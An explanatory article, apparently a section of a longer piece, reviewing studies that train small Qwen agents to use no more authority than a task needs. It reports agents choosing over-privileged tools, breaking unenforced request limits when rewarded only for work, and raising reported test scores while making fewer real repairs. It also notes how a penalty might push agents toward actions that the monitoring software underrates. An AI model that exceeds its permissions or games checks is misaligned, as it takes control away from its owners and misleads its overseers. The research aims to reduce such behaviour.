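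They therefore trained three small Qwen models on the choice itself. In the supervised stage, the models learned to imitate 1,994 example runs from a larger model, which compared the tools' permissions and treated temporary errors as a reason to retry. In the reinforcement learning stage, the models worked on new tasks and received a reward for each run:

| What the agent did | Reward |
| :- | :- |
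| Completed the task with weaker tools only | 1 |
| Tried every weaker tool, but did not complete the task with them alone | 0.3 |
| Used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

Small adjustments, mostly for length, were added to these amounts. The supervised stage was necessary for the model tested without it, whose reward collapsed to almost nothing.

After training, Qwen3-8B made over-privileged choices in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%. The rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it acts. The models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

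The training tasks did not overlap with the test tasks, but they followed the same pattern, in which a weaker tool fails once and then works. A model could therefore score well by learning to repeat any failed call, and real failures are less predictable. The benchmark also contains no task that requires a stronger tool. An agent that never escalated would look perfect on it but would be unable to help when the shop's database needed a repair.

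### A reward that subtracts excess authority

Tu and Tu trained an agent on tasks that need different amounts of authority. Their software rates every action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide scope, and leaving lasting changes. It rates each action before the action runs and again from the observed effects, and keeps the higher rating. A run's rating on each dimension is the highest that any of its actions received.

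Each task has its own allowance on each dimension, and only authority above that allowance counts as excess. If the user asks the agent to read a bug report and suggest a fix, the agent only needs to read, so editing a file is excess. If the task is to copy information from one service into another's database, the allowance covers outside access and writing.

The reward for a run is

R = 0.60S + 0.20E + 0.10H − (0.75B + 0.20P + 0.12F_r + 0.05U + 0.05F_u).

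S is task success, E is whether the agent gathered enough evidence for its answer, and H is whether it correctly decided to refer the matter to a person. P measures excess authority, with extra penalties for reading secrets. U grows with the number of actions and with repetition, and B is the severity of any action the software blocked. F_u marks malformed or unsupported actions, and F_r marks forbidden reads.

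A successful, well-supported run with no faults earns 0.80. If P is 1, the same run earns 0.60, still far more than the 0.20 for a restrained run that gathers good evidence but fails. So P mainly affects which successful method the agent prefers. The penalty for blocked actions is much heavier. As the theory of modified actions predicts, it could encourage an agent to find harmful actions that the software rates too low. The second rating is useful for this reason, because it is based on observed effects.

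Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of runs that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, mostly because the model got better at completing the tasks. It completed about 69% of runs before training and 99% after. The share of completed runs with excess authority is a better measure of restraint, and it fell from about 6.6% to 0.8%.

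They trained the model three times with different random seeds and reported full results for the best one. On a smaller set of tasks, its rate of safe success was 97.6%, compared with about 86% for the other two, which sometimes produced malformed tool calls. They chose the best seed using tasks that are also in the final test, so the headline figure probably overstates the model's performance somewhat.

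### The same task under different authorization

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built pairs of tasks that differ only in what the agent is permitted to do. In one family, the agent completes jobs using local computation and requests to an outside service. The prompt limits the number of requests, but the software doesn't enforce the limit. In the restricted version of each task, the agent can meet the goal within the limit, but at least one plan that exceeds it earns more reward than any permitted plan. The other version raises the limit and leaves the jobs, tools and scoring unchanged.

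Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with two different rewards. One counted only the work done, and the other also subtracted 1 from any run that broke a limit at any point. If, before the penalty, the best plan that breaks a limit scores V_s and the best permitted plan scores V_c, a penalty λ makes the permitted plan the better choice when λ > V_s − V_c.

| Result on the outside-service tasks | Before training | Reward for work only | With the penalty |
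| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Restricted: violations that beat every permitted plan | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Restricted: goal met with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Restricted: work done, out of 1 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Wider allowance: work done, out of 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Wider allowance: lawful use of the extra requests | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

Rewarding the agent only for doing its work made it better at the work but much worse at staying within its limits, a problem that a developer who looked only at the work would have missed. In another set of tasks, where the score came from test reports, the agent learned to raise the reported score while making fewer real repairs, much like the agents that altered tests in ImpossibleBench.

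Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, profitable violations reached 97.9% on the outside-service tasks after longer training. A company that trains agents on thousands of ordinary jobs could easily reward violations in a quarter of them by accident.

The penalty taught the agent to adjust its requests to its allowance, not just to make fewer of them. In one pair of tasks, the same trained agent made 9 requests under the smaller allowance and 17 under the larger one, and completed more work without breaking either limit. ToolPrivBench can't test for this ability because none of its tasks gives the agent a good reason to use more authority.

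The penalty was less effective when Shen added it after the agent had already learned to break limits than when it was used from the start. With the late penalty, violations of any kind on the outside-service tasks still occurred in 34 of 48 restricted runs, compared with 44 of 48 when training continued without it.

### Whether the restraint carried over

Shen's training used software that could detect each violation. In principle, the same software could have blocked the violations, which would have been more reliable than training the agent to avoid them. Tu and Tu relied on an allowance for every task, which an engineer could also enforce. The strongest reason to train restraint is therefore that it might carry over to situations where nobody has written a rule.

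Tu and Tu's trained agent safely finished all 1,020 runs on new kinds of tasks within the same environment. On ToolPrivBench with the default prompt, training barely changed the share of over-privileged choices, which went from 45.2% to 45.0%. With the least-privilege instruction, the trained agent made over-privileged choices 37.9% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the untrained agent.

Training the agent on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench's failures and convenient shortcuts, lowered the rate to 38.1% by default and 26.7% with the instruction. The agent apparently needed practice on tasks close to the new situation, and it still needed a reminder to apply what it had learned. On the tool-selection half of *FORTIS*, the original training had reduced over-privilege only from 43.3% to 40.7% among the answers that could be compared.

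Training carried over to new conditions better in Shen's agent, which kept to its limits when the prompt worded them differently and when separate allowances for each account replaced a single total. With separate allowances, it committed profitable violations in 3 of 96 restricted runs, compared with 15 before training and 75 after training on work alone.

Shen also tried workflows in which the rules change partway through. For example, an owner revises the validation rule after the agent has obtained a passing report, so the agent has to run the check again before publishing. The table shows how often agents finished these tasks without a violation.

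| New task | Before training | Reward for work only | With the penalty |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Evidence rules change | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| Evidence rules and outside permissions both change | 42% | 45% | 56% |
| Evidence rules change, in a public-services setting | 27% | 33% | 46% |

The penalty helped in all three settings, but about half of the runs in the harder ones still broke a rule. It helped even less when Shen trained an agent on software repairs and tested it on dividing up resources. After training with the penalty, the agent committed profitable violations in 17 of 62 runs, compared with 28 after training on work alone and 20 before any training. It committed at least one violation of any kind in 39 runs, the same number as before training. In this test, the penalty mainly prevented the harm that training on work alone would have done.

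Both studies trained a single model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger model might generalize restraint more broadly, but it might also find subtler violations. Neither study tested either possibility.

### What restraint and enforcement each miss

An enforced limit doesn't control which of two permitted tools an agent chooses. If the shop's agent sometimes has to write directly to the database, a rule that allows the repair will usually also allow the unnecessary write. Restraint is useful here, and also where an engineer has missed a route to some harmful outcome. A restrained agent would also request fewer risky actions, so the people at the approval gate might have fewer prompts to read, though none of these studies measured that.

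Training does not guarantee restraint, however. At the rate Tu and Tu measured after training, an agent given 500 tasks would complete about 4 with excess authority. If the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one such case would be about 98%. On an unfamiliar kind of task, the rate could return to its level before training. Tu and Tu's trained agent ignored every planted secret in the new task families, where the untrained model had tried to take them 79 times, but the test did not include an attacker who adapted to the agent's defences, as a real one could.

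The shop can make some of these choices unnecessary. It could provide the database tool only for repairs, or require approval for each direct write. If the address form fails, the agent would then have to retry it, ask for the database tool or report the problem. A trained agent is more likely to retry, and the enforced limit protects the database if it doesn't.

The harness could also retry temporary failures itself before the agent sees an error. If the two small Qwen models behaved at the shop as they did in the tests, most of their escalation would disappear without new training. The agent would still have the stronger tool for the rare task that needs it.
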